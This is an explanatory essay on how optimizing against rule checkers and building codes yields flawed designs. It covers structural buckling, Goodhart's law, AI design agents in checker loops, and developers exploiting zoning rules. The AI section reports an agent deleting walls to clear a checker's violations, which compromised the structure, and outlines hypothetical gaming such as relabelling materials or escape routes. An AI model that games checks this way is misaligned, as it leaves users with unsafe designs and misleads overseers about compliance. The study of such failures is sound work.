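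Whiteside and colleagues cite 1980s work by Feng and Moses for the general point that using less material reduces redundancy, the ability to redistribute load after damage. Feng and Moses sized truss members for the load paths used after a failure. They also stressed that the best amount of material depends on whether a failing member snaps or instead stretches while still carrying load.

*The Redundancy Matrix as a Performance Indicator for Structural Assessment* (Forster and von Scheven, 2024) describes a way to measure redundancy in a truss by giving each bar a value between 0 and 1. The values add up to the number of bars beyond those needed to keep the truss standing, so every bar in a statically determinate truss scores 0. Forster and von Scheven write that building codes mainly limit stresses and displacements and address redundancy only vaguely. German codes, for example, require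 the effect of damage to be roughly in proportion to its cause but don't specify how to quantify that. A designer can still follow the intent of such a clause, but an optimizer that works only from numerical limits will ignore it.

### When buckling loads coincide

Thompson and Hunt (1974), in *Dangers of structural optimization*, warned that optimizing a structure can make its strength very sensitive to small flaws. A structure can often buckle in several ways, each at a different load, and this sensitivity can arise because optimization tends to bring those loads closer together.

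A stiffened panel, a thin metal skin with ribs attached, shows how this happens. The skin can ripple between the ribs (local buckling), or the whole panel can bow like a squeezed ruler (overall buckling). Each kind of buckling can be fairly harmless if the two occur at very different loads. But an optimizer thins a skin that is stronger than necessary and trims ribs that are too stiff. Lillico, Butler and colleagues explain in *Optimum Design and Testing of a Post-Buckled Stiffened Panel* that this typically makes the two loads almost equal. Because a rippled skin adds less to the panel's bending stiffness, the whole panel then bows at a lower load than the one calculated for a flat skin, and it may collapse suddenly.

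Separate checks can miss an interaction even in a single column. In *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala, 2016), the designer chooses a column's width and the strength of its metal. An approach the paper calls naive checks separately that the design load will not crush the column and that the column will not buckle. Neither check accounts for the fact that compression uses up some of the metal's capacity to resist bending. According to the paper's formula, which includes this effect, a perfectly straight column that passes both checks with nothing to spare would buckle at about 62% of the design load.

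Kouhia and colleagues define cost as the metal's strength multiplied by its volume. By that measure, a column 19% wider in metal 29% weaker would cost exactly the same, so the naive problem gives no reason to choose it. The column would pass both checks, but its buckling load would be about 78% of the design load.

Flaws lower the strength further. In this model the loss grows with the two-thirds power of the column's initial tilt, so halving the tilt removes only about 37% of the loss. When Kouhia and colleagues minimized sensitivity to flaws along with cost, the best design always used the weakest metal allowed, which produced the stockiest column.

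Ferrari and Sigmund tested their optimized columns in simulation with a sideways push equal to one-thousandth of the main load. The trusses that satisfied the buckling requirement failed at 88 to 90% of their predicted buckling load, while the starting design carried more than its predicted load without failing. The optimizer had left no margin above the requirement, so a truss that fell 10% short of the prediction also fell 10% short of the requirement. Columns modelled as frames, whose bars resist bending, fell only 1 to 2% short of the prediction.

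Physical tests have produced this kind of failure too. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues (2001), including Thompson's co-author Hunt, compressed five aluminium panels until they collapsed. They had designed the panels, in three shapes, with a fast optimization program based on the standard linear theory of buckling. Different kinds of buckling interacted in every collapse. They highlight a "violently unstable and unpredictable" collapse that combined overall buckling with buckling of the ribs, and that could happen even when the first ripples in the skin pushed the panel in the opposite direction. Because all five panels were optimized, the tests confirm that the failure is real but do not measure how much of it was due to optimization.

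In a related set of tests, Lillico and colleagues used the same program but set it to assume that the panel was already bowed by 1/500 of its length. They also allowed the skin to ripple well below the design load, as aircraft panels can safely do. All four panels they built carried more than the design load of 69 kilonewtons, failing at between 71.6 and 77.0 kilonewtons. But from some starting points the program produced designs that fell well short of the design load, and the engineers used their judgment to pick the final design from several runs.

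These are aircraft panels, and most parts of a building are much stockier, though thin-walled steel is more like the panels. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Buckling strength sensitivity for thin-walled tubes with complex imperfections*, say that tubes like those in wind turbine towers have many nearly equal buckling loads simply because of their shape, which makes their strength highly variable. In other structures, optimization itself creates the problem. *Towards solving large scale topology optimization problems with buckling constraints* (2019) lists the clustering of many kinds of buckling as a known difficulty that grows as an optimization proceeds.

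### A thousand attempts at one checker

In these examples the checks were too narrow, but the software carried them out correctly. A search can also find bad designs that a checker passes by mistake. Suppose a checker wrongly passes 1% of bad designs and its errors are independent. If a designer submits three bad designs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. After 69 bad designs the chance is about 50%, and after a thousand it is 99.996%.

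Cost makes this worse, because breaking a rule often saves money. Suppose a search generates 500 good designs and 500 bad ones, and all the bad ones are cheaper. The checker passes every good design and has an independent 1% chance of passing each bad one, so it passes five bad designs on average. About 99% of the designs that pass are good. But the optimizer returns the cheapest design that passes, so it returns a bad one if any bad design passes, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A checker's overall accuracy can therefore be a very poor guide to whether the design that gets built is good.

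In one respect, assuming that errors are independent overstates the search's chance of finding a false pass. Most checkers are deterministic, so near-copies of a design will usually get the same verdict, and a thousand variations on one floor plan may amount to only a handful of independent attempts. But the search can also reuse an error once it has found one. If a program ignores columns when it measures parking bays, a search that finds one bay that wrongly passes can repeat it throughout the car park.

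### Selected errors and untested regions

The problem with optimizing a proxy is usually called Goodhart's law. In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. Two of them require only that someone select whatever scores best, and these correspond to the two ways an optimizer can go wrong with a building code.

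In "regressional" Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus some random error:

M = G + error

M is the measured score and G is the true value (a number, not the set of good designs). A design with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has an error in its favor. If G and the error are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, then on average half of any high score is error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate will usually be a less exceptional player than his height suggests. The false passes arise in the same way, because the search selects for the checker's mistakes along with real savings.

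In "extremal" Goodhart, which does not depend on luck, the proxy tracks the goal well over the observed range, but selection pushes designs out of that range. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this commonly happens because people base a simplified measure on observations of a system before anyone has optimized it. Checking each kind of buckling separately works well when the buckling loads are far apart, but optimization brings them together. Checking members one at a time works well when only a few are at the limit. According to Whiteside and colleagues, the safety factors in the Eurocodes, Europe's structural codes, come from probability theory calibrated to historic engineering practice. If the structures behind that calibration had spare capacity that the rules did not require, the factors may be too low for structures without it.

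A regulator can reduce selected errors by using a more accurate checker or adding a second one that makes different mistakes. A regulator who knows roughly how large the errors are can also discount a high score in advance. None of this helps with a proxy that is correct for every building so far but wrong for the next kind. *Embedded Agency* adds that the breakdown may not appear under weak optimization and can then appear abruptly. An inspector could audit a hundred ordinary buildings, find the member checks adequate, and learn little about how well those checks will work on optimized buildings.

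The harm that selected errors do depends on how large the rare ones can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same model, a measure equal to the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the effect is very weak, and pushing for a higher score still brings a better result. If the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are rare but not negligible, and among the highest scores, a higher score goes with a worse outcome. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They find that this does not change the nature of the effect when both have thin tails, but they construct a case with a thin-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error in which over-optimization does occur.

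When an optimizer searches for designs that pass a software checker, the size of the checker's worst error matters more than its average accuracy. Checking software makes both small and large errors. A program that mismeasures corridors by a centimetre or two can do only limited damage, however hard a search exploits it. But a program that looks for a slab's thickness under the wrong property name will pass a slab of any thickness.

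### Putting the missing risks into the problem

Engineers have worked on these problems for decades, and their main response is to formulate the optimization problem better. Reliability-based optimization does this by adding a limit on the probability of failure. Feng and Moses (1986), in *A Method of Structural Optimization Based on Structural System Reliability*, sized members so that the whole structure met a reliability target. In the ten-member example, limiting the whole structure's probability of failure to 0.0016 would rule out trimming every member to β = 3.

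To use this method, an engineer has to know how loads and strengths vary, how strongly the failures of different members are correlated, and how the structure can fail. Feng and Moses identified the failure modes by increasing the load in steps. Any mode the analysis misses adds nothing to the calculated probability of failure, so the optimization does not guard against it.

Optimization can also take flaws into account. Ferrari and Sigmund added limits on how the column behaves just after it begins to buckle. In simulation, the new columns carried more than their predicted buckling loads despite the sideways push. The truss used 674 bars, compared with 328 in the one with only a buckling requirement. The new designs were also less stiff. Under load, the truss deflected 20.5% more than the one designed for stiffness alone, and the frame deflected 37.4% more.

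Other methods need a description of the flaws themselves. *Reliability-based design optimization of imperfect shells using adaptive kriging meta-models* (2012) considers a ring-stiffened cylinder with two shapes of dent, chosen to match the most critical buckling patterns of the initial design. As the optimizer changes the cylinder, a different dent may become the most dangerous. The paper acknowledges that a finer study would include a wider range of dents and update them at each step.

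Fail-safe optimization addresses lost redundancy by requiring the structure to work after specified damage. The number of damage cases grows quickly, from 190 possible pairs of removed members in a 20-member truss to 36,856 in a 272-member truss. Whiteside and colleagues report that a study by Stolpe solved a problem of the larger size in about three and a half hours. They also find that all current fail-safe tools treat the loss of a member as if the load shifted gradually. When a member breaks suddenly, the structure overshoots its new resting position, which briefly raises the forces in it, so a design that passes may still be unsafe.

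An optimizer can also satisfy a damage requirement literally. Kirby and colleagues, in work covered by the same review, studied trusses that had to survive the loss of any one member. They proposed that the theoretical optimum would keep the layout of the ordinary, fragile truss but replace each solid bar with a bundle of thin, nearly parallel ones, so that losing one thin bar would hardly matter. This may be a reasonable defence against a crack, which affects a single bar, but a lorry or a fire would destroy the whole bundle. Fairclough and colleagues responded by defining damage as a zone in which every bar fails, which rules out tight bundles. Even this requirement protects only against damage of the specified size and shape.

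Human mistakes are the hardest thing to specify. Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues point out that conventional reliability theory leaves gross errors in design and construction to quality control, which is imperfect. One remedy is to give every member a "latent" probability of failing for reasons outside the normal calculation, and then to minimize construction cost plus the expected cost of collapse. Whiteside and colleagues reproduce such results from a study by da Silva and colleagues. With a latent probability of zero, the best truss was statically determinate, with no spare members. The best design cost 2% more to build at a probability of 0.001 and nearly four times as much at 0.1. As the probability rose, the optimum changed to a truss with redundancy. An optimizer can calculate how much redundancy is worth its cost, but only after someone has estimated how often builders and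 engineers make serious mistakes.

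## What do AI design agents do with a code checker?

The optimizers in the last section varied quantities that an engineer had chosen in advance, such as the thickness of a bar. A design agent, an AI system that produces or changes a design, often has more freedom. It can start from a short written request for a two-storey hotel, write code that draws the building, and then move, relabel or delete parts of it. Many of these agents use an LLM in a loop with a checker:

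1. The agent drafts a building model from the request.
2. The checker tests the model against its rules and lists the violations.
3. The agent reads the list and edits the model.
4. The checker tests the new version, and the loop stops when the list is empty or a budget of attempts runs out.

An agent can clear a code checker's list of violations by deleting the offending elements instead of fixing them. Many rules have the form "every door must meet this condition", so deleting a door that breaks the rule satisfies it, and a building with no doors also complies. Checkers can add rules of the form "there must be at least one door", but these protect only the elements that someone thought to require.

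### Text2BIM

*Text2BIM* (Du, Esser and colleagues, 2024) describes such a loop in detail. Four LLM agents share the work. The first expands the user's request and can ask the second, the Architect, for a layout with coordinates. The third, the Programmer, then writes code that builds the model in a commercial design program, using 26 functions such as "create wall", "move" and "delete element". Solibri, a model-checking program, checks the result. The fourth agent, the Reviewer, reads Solibri's report and suggests fixes to the Programmer. If problems remain after three attempts, a human designer takes over.

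Solibri applied 30 rules. Some concern data, such as a unique identifier for every component. Others require the model to contain walls, doors, windows, slabs, roofs and rooms. The most complex rules concern geometry. Components must not overlap, roofs and slabs must connect to the walls that support them, and every door and window must belong to a wall. Du and colleagues chose the rules to improve the quality of the models and state that the rules are not a building-code check. The results therefore show how agents respond to a checker, but not how well their designs comply with building law.

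In tests reported in a later revision of the paper, Du and colleagues gave 25 requests to each of three LLMs from 2025, three times each. This produced 534 building models, including intermediate versions. The finished models passed between 97 and 99% of the rules on average, depending on the LLM. That figure makes the models look better than they are, because a building model with ten pairs of overlapping slabs breaks only one rule out of 30, so the researchers also counted individual issues. The hardest requests started with up to 12 issues. By the last round, two of the LLMs, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had resolved about 70% of all the issues detected.

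The agents did best when a problem had one obvious fix. They created rooms when the model had none, and in one case they lowered or raised a floating roof to meet the walls. They often failed when there were several possible fixes, as when two partition walls crossed and either could move. New or relocated elements sometimes collided with others, so the number of issues could rise for a round or two before falling as the agent changed its approach, for example by deleting the elements that caused trouble.

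### The deleted walls

In one case, the upper two floors of a building had overlapping and nested walls, doors and windows, and the agent deleted parts of the walls on those floors. Du and colleagues report that this reduced the number of issues the checker found but compromised the building's structural integrity. They attribute the failure to the agent's poor understanding of three-dimensional space, since it worked only from code and the text of the checker's report. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to fool the checker.

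Deletion is sometimes the right repair. The guidance for two of the rules recommends it, one for duplicate components and the other for doors or windows that belong to no wall. But if the user asked for a door and the agent placed it slightly off the wall, deleting it would clear the violation and leave the user without the door they requested. Du and colleagues do not report how many issues were resolved by deletion, so their 70% includes an unknown number of bad repairs.

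They also describe a case in which the Architect planned a hexagonal building with a single open space, but the next agent left that space out of its instructions, and the first model had no rooms. The loop added rooms in the second round, which satisfied the rule that rooms must exist, but the new layout differed significantly from the Architect's plan.

### What human reviewers found

Du and colleagues also had four people with backgrounds in engineering, architecture and construction assess the quality of 75 finished building models, one for each pairing of request and LLM. One request was for a community centre with a central hall and six small rooms around it, each with a door to the hall and an outside window. The checker's 30 rules could not test whether a building matched the request. Two of the three LLMs passed every rule in every run on this request, but the reviewers found that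 all three had made errors on it.

The reviewers were harsher when they judged the models as real buildings. They found unsupported roof overhangs, walls that were too thin, and floor connections that could not carry their loads. The buildings also had no stairs, because no rule required them and the agents had no function for making them. All nine versions of a two-storey hotel passed every rule, although guests could not have reached the upper floor. The agents were not exploiting the checker, since they had no way to add stairs. Newer LLMs probably place walls and doors better, but they could still pass these 30 rules without stairs.

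*A Modular Reference Architecture for MCP-Servers Enabling Agentic BIM Interaction* (Heimig-Elschner, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that also compared rule scores with human judgment. The researchers rebuilt a simplified Text2BIM with one agent and no checking loop, ran six requests five times each, and scored the resulting models with rules and by manual review on a five-point scale. The two measures broadly agreed on four of the requests. But the models for one request met 95% of the rules and averaged 3.5 in the review, while those for another met 48.9% and averaged 3.9. The agent received no feedback from the rules, so gaming cannot explain the mismatch. Adding a loop to raise the rule score would mean optimizing a measure that was already unreliable.

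### Checks written for each request

In *A Self-Verification Framework Toward Reliable Text-to-BIM Generation*, Sesterhenn, Nithyanantham and colleagues (2026) object that Text2BIM's predefined checks "may lose task-specific requirements". Their system writes new checks for every request. One agent, the Specifier, turns the request into two lists. The first contains requirements that standard software can test, such as the number of rooms. The second contains requirements about shape and layout, for which another agent writes and runs checking code. A third agent builds the model and revises it in response to the results of both sets of checks.

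They tried this on one request, for a simple wooden house with two levels, four rooms per level and a gable roof. The first version failed all five requirements they list. By the third round, the model had eight rooms, a gable roof, and walls and slabs marked as timber. By the fifth, its outer shell was more complete. But the agent never linked the rooms to their storeys, so the file recorded eight rooms but not the requested four per level.

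An agent could satisfy some of these checks with labels. It could mark a wall as timber without changing anything else about it, or reach a count of eight rooms by drawing room boundaries where no walls exist. Sesterhenn and colleagues report neither tactic, but they report that the agent had trouble deleting elements reliably, which would have made deletion a poor way to game this checker.

Checks written for each request match what the user wants more closely, but this approach makes the Specifier a single point of failure. If it misses a requirement, the checks and the feedback both omit it. The example includes no separate expert assessment of the house, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. Sesterhenn and colleagues suggest adding rules written by people, which would catch at least the omissions that someone had foreseen.

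### Staying close to the original design

Another approach starts with a human's design and changes it as little as possible. Wu, Nousias and Borrmann (2025), in *Design Healing framework for automated code compliance*, apply it to International Building Code rules, such as those on corridor width and room size. Their program does not use an LLM to make the edits. When a check fails, it traces which parts of the building affect the result, tries many combinations of values for the most influential dimensions, and ranks the compliant variants by how close they are to the original. It first searches for changes that leave the connections between rooms unchanged, and widens the search only if it finds no solution.

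A program that prefers small changes partly protects design intentions that no rule covers. If an architect placed a wall to give a room morning light, the program will tend to leave it there. Text2BIM's agents had no comparable reason to keep a wall that was causing violations. However, the smallest change that passes usually leaves little margin. If a corridor is 1.0 metre wide and the minimum is 1.2, the smallest compliant change widens it to exactly 1.2 metres. Any defect that the checker missed in the original design is also likely to remain.

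The same violation can be fixed in very different ways. In *The Beginning, Not the End*, Wu, Fuchs and colleagues work through four rules from the same code, one of which requires a ceiling height of at least 7 feet 6 inches along escape routes. A designer can raise a low ceiling or send the escape route through a taller part of the building. Rerouting is legitimate if people will actually go that way, but an agent might only relabel which rooms in the model form the escape route, while people would still leave through the low corridor. The paper is theoretical and tests no agent, so this is only a possibility. But it does give a reason why bad repairs are likely: checkers' reports usually name the objects that break a rule but not the other parts of the building that depend on them.

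Tests of individual edits show how easily an agent can damage those other parts. In *BIBIMBAP*, Kujat, Nithyanantham and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs 100 small tasks, such as moving a wall or deleting a door. The best LLM, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 50.2%. The LLMs often removed the right object but left the building model inconsistent, for example by deleting a door and leaving its opening in the wall.

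The benchmark also has loopholes. Kujat and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can delete an element, redraw it and get credit for a correct update even if the element has lost its other properties, which might include a fire rating. In another task, GPT-5.4 had to identify the door that people would perceive as the entrance. It searched the doors' data for keywords, found none, and answered with the first door, which happened to be correct.

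### Structural agents and tests outside the loop

In structural design, the checker can include a physical simulation. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) have LLM agents size beams, trusses and frames, then calculate the stresses and deflections. If a beam bends 21% too far, for example, the agent receives that figure and an instruction to deepen the beam or use a stronger material, but not to make it smaller. The loop allows up to ten rounds. Over 44 cases, compliance rose from 56.8% to 98.6%, while the designs used about 5.8% less material.

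A loop that repeats until a check passes should do well on that check, so the compliance rate is weak evidence about anything the check leaves out. An agent might also reduce the deflection by shortening the span or lowering the assumed load. Luo and colleagues do not report an agent doing this, and a user of their system could catch it, because the system shows the dimensions, supports and loads for the user to confirm before each calculation.

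*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the kind of separate test that such a loop needs. In its system, PE-Loop, an LLM chooses changes from a menu, such as adding a structural wall, and a program finds the smallest columns that pass a simulation of gravity, wind and earthquake loads. The loop is limited to 15 simulations, and the agent may report that it cannot find a solution. The finished designs then go through three tests that the loop never used: a simulation with recorded earthquakes, another with varying wind, and a rule on the proportions of beams. For each LLM, the table gives the share of 390 answers that passed.

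| LLM in PE-Loop | Checks in the loop | Earthquake test | Wind test | Beam rule | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91% | 61% | 70% | 46% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 77% | 58% | 69% | 35% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 Fast | 77% | 59% | 67% | 40% | 27% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 62% | 71% | 43% | 28% |

With every LLM, fewer than half of the designs that passed inside the loop also passed everything outside it. This does not prove exploitation, because the agent did not have the beam rule, and a design can fail an unfamiliar test even if the agent never searched for weaknesses. General-purpose agents had a similar drop. For example, Claude Code's pass rate with GLM 5.2 Fast fell from 87% to 30%. Choosing the smallest passing column does remove slack that might have helped in the later tests. Testing the same designs with larger columns would show how much of the drop came from that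 choice.

Jiang and colleagues also replaced the simulation with an LLM judge and kept the rest of the system the same. Of the designs the judge accepted, 58% broke the rules. An agent in that loop could get many bad designs accepted without finding a subtle loophole.

### How much exploitation is on record?

There is little direct evidence of design agents exploiting a checker. The deleted walls in Text2BIM are the clearest case, but Text2BIM does not report how often such edits occurred. The other routes described here are mostly hypothetical.

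This may be partly because these systems use LLMs that were not trained on the checker's verdicts and allow only a few rounds of revision, so an agent has little opportunity to discover and repeat a trick. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through repeated trials to obtain a higher reward, would give it far more opportunities.

Researchers already use reinforcement learning to train heating and cooling controllers in building-energy simulators such as EnergyPlus. The reward typically favours low energy use and penalizes uncomfortable temperatures. If the penalty used a building's average temperature, a controller could overheat one room and underheat another without losing reward. Documented examples of such exploits in building control are hard to find, so this remains a possibility.

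## How have designers met prescriptive rules and defeated their purpose?

Human designers have been finding gaps in written rules for much longer than AI agents have. A developer whose floor space is limited has good reason to look for designs that comply and sell for more, and once a city approves one, other developers can copy it. This optimization is slow, with years between attempts. It also leaves public documents in which officials explain what a rule was for and why a design that met it was unwelcome.

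Three of the four cases here involve limits on floor area, which in New York belong to zoning and not to the building code. They are prescriptive rules all the same. A city typically sets a ratio for each district:

permitted floor area = ratio × area of the site

A floor area ratio of 10 allows 200,000 square feet of floor on a 20,000-square-foot site. The limit keeps the amount of building in proportion to the land, but only if the city counts the right floors and measures the right site.

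### A quantity the rule does not count

New York's Zoning Resolution does not count floor space for mechanical equipment, such as boilers and water tanks, toward a building's total floor area. The New York City Planning Commission (2019) explained in its report on changing the rule that buildings need these spaces to function. The rule did not limit the height of mechanical floors. Higher apartments have better views and sell for more, so some developers put very tall mechanical floors low in a tower and stacked the apartments on top. New Yorkers called these floors mechanical voids.

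City planners reviewed ten years of residential construction to find out how common the voids were. They found no excessive mechanical space in the more than 700 buildings they checked in districts where other rules limit height. They also looked at more than 80 new buildings, mostly in Manhattan, in districts that allow towers with no explicit height limit. A typical mechanical floor there was 10 to 25 feet high, but seven existing or proposed buildings had mechanical spaces totaling 80 to 190 feet in height. The exemption was worth exploiting only where no other rule limited height, so a review of just the first 700 buildings would have missed the problem.

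The voids also got around a second rule. In some of the tower districts, 55% of a building's floor area must be below 150 feet, which keeps much of its bulk near the ground. Developers often placed the void just above that height. The void did not legally count as floor area, so it raised every apartment above it without affecting the percentage.

Nobody seriously disputed that these designs were legal. An industry association pointed out that the Department of Buildings and the city's zoning appeals board had accepted them, and that the planning department had confirmed in a 2017 letter that the zoning text did not explicitly regulate the height of mechanical space. The Planning Commission agreed that earlier interpretations had not prohibited the seven designs, but found that they "serve no purpose other than to artificially elevate residential units".

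The City Council approved an amendment on May 29, 2019. The planners had proposed a limit of 25 feet, the Commission raised it to 30 after hearing from engineers, and the Council cut it back to 25, according to Our Town's *City cracks down on building voids*. Taller mechanical floors are still legal, but they now count toward the building's floor area limit. Kramer Levin's *Citywide Mechanical Voids Text Amendment*, a law firm's summary, explains that the city divides the height of the space in feet by 25 and rounds to the nearest whole number. An 80-foot void therefore counts as three floors and a 190-foot void as eight, and the developer has to give up that much floor area elsewhere in the building.

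The drafters tried to anticipate how developers would design around the limit. The city adds together all the mechanical floors within 75 feet of one another, because a developer might otherwise split one void into several short ones with ordinary floors between them. The limit also covers the non-residential part of a building if that part is less than a quarter of the total, because a developer might otherwise assign a void to a small shop at the base of the tower. Some in the industry asked the Commission to exempt beams and trusses inside mechanical floors, but it refused because developers could then have used oversized structural supports to gain height.

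The amendment still leaves some gaps. Because of the rounding, a 26-foot space and a 37-foot space both count as one floor, so a developer who has already exceeded the limit can add 11 feet without any more floor area being counted. Mechanical floors of 25 feet still don't count as floor area if they are far enough apart, and on a plain reading of the text they could take up about a quarter of a tower's height. The amendment also doesn't cover open-air gaps, although about half of the community boards that reviewed it wanted them included. The Municipal Art Society of New York's *Proposed Mechanical Voids Regulation Does Not Go Far Enough* (2019) argued for a rule with broader physical and geographical scope.

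The amendment also penalizes towers that need tall plant rooms for real equipment. Engineers told the Commission that ducts and pipes for efficient heat recovery can need more than 25 feet, and most of the professionals who gave an estimate thought 30 to 35 feet would be more reasonable. A tower with a 34-foot plant room filled with this equipment now loses a floor's worth of space. When the NYC Department of City Planning later proposed a similar rule for central business districts, it set the limit at 35 feet.

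Hong Kong's government also left floor space uncounted, but as a deliberate reward. *Efficacy of Gross Floor Area Concession Policy* describes a policy, begun in 2001, that let developers exclude green and amenity features from a building's gross floor area. According to a practice note from the Hong Kong Planning Department, the incentives were meant to encourage the industry to improve the environmental performance of new buildings throughout their life. Balconies were among the features that qualified. The Building Authority granted the exemption under a legal power to modify the rules in special circumstances, so it was not automatic.

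The Hong Kong Development Bureau's *A Sample Study on Gross Floor Area (GFA) Concessions Granted to Buildings* examined 97 developments. The table gives the average concession of each type as a share of a building's actual gross floor area.

| Concession | High-density housing | Medium-density housing | Low-density housing | Non-residential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for land given to public use | 1% | none | none | 4% |
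| Car parks | 13% | 42% | 32% | 12% |
| Plant rooms and similar | 9% | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| Green and amenity features | 17% | 15% | 14% | 6% |
| Total | 40% | 67% | 57% | 37% |

Car parks make up most of the two largest totals. Green and amenity features averaged 14 to 17% in housing, but the share varied widely between buildings. Of two high-density developments, Centre Place had 26% and Queen's Terrace had 3%. The averages are only a rough guide to the whole city, because officials chose 55 of the developments at random and then added 42 others, including 30 dense residential ones.

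Even a moderate percentage was worth a lot of money. Young Post's *Concessions on buildings' green features* gives the hypothetical example of a project limited to 61,300 square metres without the concession. Green features at 23%, a level some developments had reached, would raise this to about 75,400 square metres and add HK$1.47 billion in sales.

A building qualified for the exemption by having a certain feature, whether or not the feature improved environmental performance. Bay windows qualified for a concession too. EdgeProp reports that they took up more than 5% of a flat's area and made it hotter indoors. It also reports that the Hong Kong Institute of Architects was disappointed when the government decided to shrink them instead of ending the concession.

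The government's new policy capped most green and amenity features at 10% of a development's total floor area. According to a Hong Kong Legislative Council paper, officials issued the detailed rules on January 31, 2011, effective that April. The policy as first announced did not cover glass curtain walls, which could add 20 square feet to a flat's saleable area. EdgeProp estimated that a developer could sell that extra area for about HK$290,000 in one expensive building. A director of the Hong Kong Green Building Council warned that flats with curtain walls might use more energy, because the walls let in more sun and their windows usually cannot open fully.

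### A definition the designer can reshape

A developer can also build more by enlarging the site on paper. New York applies its floor-area ratio to a "zoning lot", which Kramer Levin's *Zoning and Land Use a Tale of Two Cities* describes as the basic unit of land for measuring compliance. At a ratio of 10, every 1,000 square feet of land added to the lot allows another 10,000 square feet of floor area, wherever on the lot the added land lies.

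The developer of 200 Amsterdam Avenue, a 55-storey apartment tower on Manhattan's Upper West Side, assembled a 39-sided zoning lot that included parts of tax lots, the parcels into which the city divides land for property tax. The Zoning Resolution requires a zoning lot to be either a single "unsubdivided" piece of land or a combination of at least two "lots of record". The challengers' statement, the Municipal Art Society of New York's *Appellate Divison Decision in 200 Amsterdam is Absurd and Unreasonable* (2021), argues that this text clearly excludes partial tax lots, because a piece of a tax lot is neither a whole lot nor an unsubdivided tract. But the Department of Buildings had historically allowed partial tax lots. It gave the developer a permit in 2017, and the zoning appeals board upheld it.

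In February 2020 a judge of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, overturned the board's decision. According to Kramer Levin's *Court of Appeals Declines to Hear 200 Amsterdam Avenue Appeal*, the judge found that the board's reading contradicted the plain language of the definition, and that the developer could not reasonably rely on the department's old interpretation because the department had already announced plans to change it. The judge ordered the developer to demolish part of the tower. The order did not specify how many floors, but one estimate was more than 20.

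The Appellate Division reversed this ruling in March 2021. The court found the definition ambiguous, according to Zetlin & De Chiara's *New York City Developer Prevails in Appeals Court* (2021). The state's highest court declined to hear a further appeal, and the tower kept all its floors.

In the terms of the first section, the trial judge placed the tower in C but not in R, because officials had wrongly approved a design that broke the rule. The appeal judges accepted an interpretation that put it in R. The two courts disagreed about how the text applied to the same lot, so whether a design is in R is not always as clear as it is for a 200-foot walk to an exit. Neither ruling settles whether the tower is in G. *In the Matter of Committee for Environmentally Sound Development*, from the Appellate Division of the Supreme Court of New York, opens by saying that the appeal was about whether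 the trial judge had been right to annul the board's approval. A judge can find an official's interpretation acceptable without deciding that a 39-sided lot serves any planning purpose.

The Department of Buildings has since issued a memo that bars partial tax lots, according to Mondaq's *Build Me a Building as Fast as You Can*. Developers can no longer trim a lot to whatever shape gives the best result, but they can still combine whole lots, which the definition expressly allows.

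### A form the drafters did not foresee

The Citicorp tower in Manhattan, completed in 1977, is often taught as a near-disaster that the building code permitted. The tower stands on a central core and four 114-foot legs, which are under the middle of each side instead of at the corners because a church occupied one corner of the site. In 1978, its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, concluded that diagonal winds, which strike a corner and push on two sides at once, could overload the tower's braces. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2007), he estimated that the tower could withstand only the kind of storm that comes every 16 years, although it was supposed to withstand a 50-year storm. Workers secretly strengthened the joints at night.

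According to *Blown Away*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, LeMessurier had told a student that the city's code required him to consider only winds blowing straight at a side of the tower. If he was right, the tower met a rule whose drafters had not imagined a building with legs at the middle of its sides.

The text of the code is evidence against this. New York City's *Loads*, the code's chapter on loads, states: "Wind shall be assumed to act from any direction." This quotation is from a later printing, but a NIST comparison of building codes found the same requirement in the 1968 code, which was in force when LeMessurier designed the tower. The comparison also reports that the wind rules had not changed by 2001. A memo from New York City's Department of Buildings, written after a steel frame collapsed in Queens, repeats the requirement.

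Some experts have nevertheless read the code as LeMessurier did. In *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*, Kremer writes that the city dropped the phrase "from any direction" when it adopted its new code in 1968, but NIST's comparison contradicts this claim. In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019) conclude that the code "can be interpreted" as letting the designer of a square building apply the wind to one side at a time. A designer might reasonably do this after deciding that straight-on winds are the worst case.

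The code's wind table makes that interpretation harder to defend. New York City's *Reference Standard RS 9 Loads* gives the pressure per square foot of "projected" surface, which most naturally means the building's outline as the wind meets it. Seen from a corner, a square tower of width B is about 1.41B wide. The same pressure on this wider outline gives a diagonal force 1.41 times as large, equal to the full straight-on force acting on two adjacent sides at once. If this inference is right, the code required LeMessurier to check the load combination that later alarmed him.

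LeMessurier may have checked diagonal winds. Kremer quotes two senior members of his firm who said engineers normally considered these winds for tall buildings. One recalled that LeMessurier had studied them early in the design and decided they were not the critical case. The other said the unusual structure made it "seem obvious" that a tower strong enough for straight-on winds could withstand diagonal ones.

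Later work at NIST by Park and colleagues suggests that this first judgment was correct. They modelled a tower of similar shape, using wind-tunnel pressures recorded at 400 points. The forces in the legs were 20 to 30% lower in diagonal winds than in straight-on winds. The most heavily loaded of the 12 members they examined reached 99.7% of its capacity in straight-on winds and 68.7% in diagonal ones.

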